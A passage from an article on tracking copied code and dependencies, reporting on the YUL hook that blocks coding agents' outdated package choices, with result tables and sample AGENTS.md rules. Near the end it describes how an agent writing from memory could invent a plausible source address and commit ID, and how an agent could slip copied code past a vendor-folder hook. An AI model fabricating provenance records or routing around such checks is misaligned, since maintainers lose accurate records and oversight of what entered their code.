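The policy would depend on the kind of copy. For a vendored library, the manager would compare file hashes with known vulnerable versions. For copied source code, it would check that the two projects' licences are compatible. For a fork, it would require developers to name the upstream commit in each ported fix, as Linux kernel developers often do. The most general proposal is a hook, a small program that runs when a developer commits code or opens a pull request. It would record the source address, the commit and any local changes at the time of copying, while somebody still knows them.

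Avoiding false alerts may be the hardest part. He and colleagues examined 326 possible licence conflicts in popular projects and confirmed only 39. A tool that reported all 326 would raise about seven false alarms for each real conflict, and developers would soon ignore it. The hash search also produced many coincidental matches.

### Blocking an agent's mistakes

Coding agents already have hooks that can enforce rules about declared packages. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built one, called YUL, that checks every package version an agent tries to add. If the version isn't the latest, or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and tells the agent what to use, and the agent has to try again.

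The researchers wrote 60 tasks for six package systems and ran each three times with two agents. The tasks never mentioned packages, so the agents decided whether to use one.

| Result | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an outdated version without YUL | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
| Corrected an outdated version with YUL | 39 of 42 runs (93%) | 52 of 54 runs (96%) |

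The agents did worst when they wrote a version number from memory. For GitHub Actions, which has no installation command, all 60 runs without YUL used outdated versions. Agents that used a command such as "go get" usually received the latest version.

YUL failed in five runs. In two, DeepSeek treated the correction as a possible attack because the suggested release was newer than the model's training data. In another two, Opus declared the package in a part of the manifest that YUL couldn't read. In the last, compatibility required an older version.

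Requiring the latest release also conflicts with a waiting period for new releases. If an agent had chosen bee-js 13.2.0 during the 75 minutes when the malicious 13.3.0 was available, YUL would have directed it to 13.3.0. A safer rule would be to use the newest release that has passed the team's waiting period.

YUL checks only manifests and installation commands, so it wouldn't detect an agent copying packlet's files into "vendor/packlet" or writing its own compressor. In 34 of its 180 runs without YUL, Opus didn't declare the expected package, so such cases aren't rare.

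### Can a team tell agents to record what they copy?

A team can write such a rule in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, files of instructions that agents read before they start work. It might say:

An AI agent that copies code from another project should put it in `vendor/<name>` and record its repository, full commit hash and licence in `vendor/<name>.txt`. It should save local changes as patches in `vendor/patches/<name>`. If it doesn't know the code's source, it should stop and ask.

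If you replace a package with new code, record the package's name
and version and the functions you replaced.
```

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2% of the instruction sets it examined. The rules were mostly about code conventions, building the project and how the agent should work.

There is less evidence that agents obey these rules. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which agents generally followed their instruction files, though this didn't consistently help them complete tasks. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests four agents on 106 issues in projects with policies on AI contributions, including rules about disclosure. This is the closest test of whether agents would follow a rule about copied code, but an agent can disclose that it is an AI without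 looking anything up. No published study appears to have tested whether agents record the source of code they copy.

Even an obedient agent may get the record wrong. If it writes a function from memory, it may not know the source, and it could invent a plausible address and commit ID. For vendored files, the automated check on packlet would catch an invented record, because the commit wouldn't exist or the files wouldn't match. It can't catch a missing record, so the build should also fail if a folder inside "vendor" has none.

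A hook could enforce this earlier by blocking an agent from writing to "vendor" until it supplies a source the hook can download. The agent could still paste packlet's code into one of the site's own files. The team would need to run a clone detector on each pull request to find such copies, and the detector might miss code that had been thoroughly rewritten.
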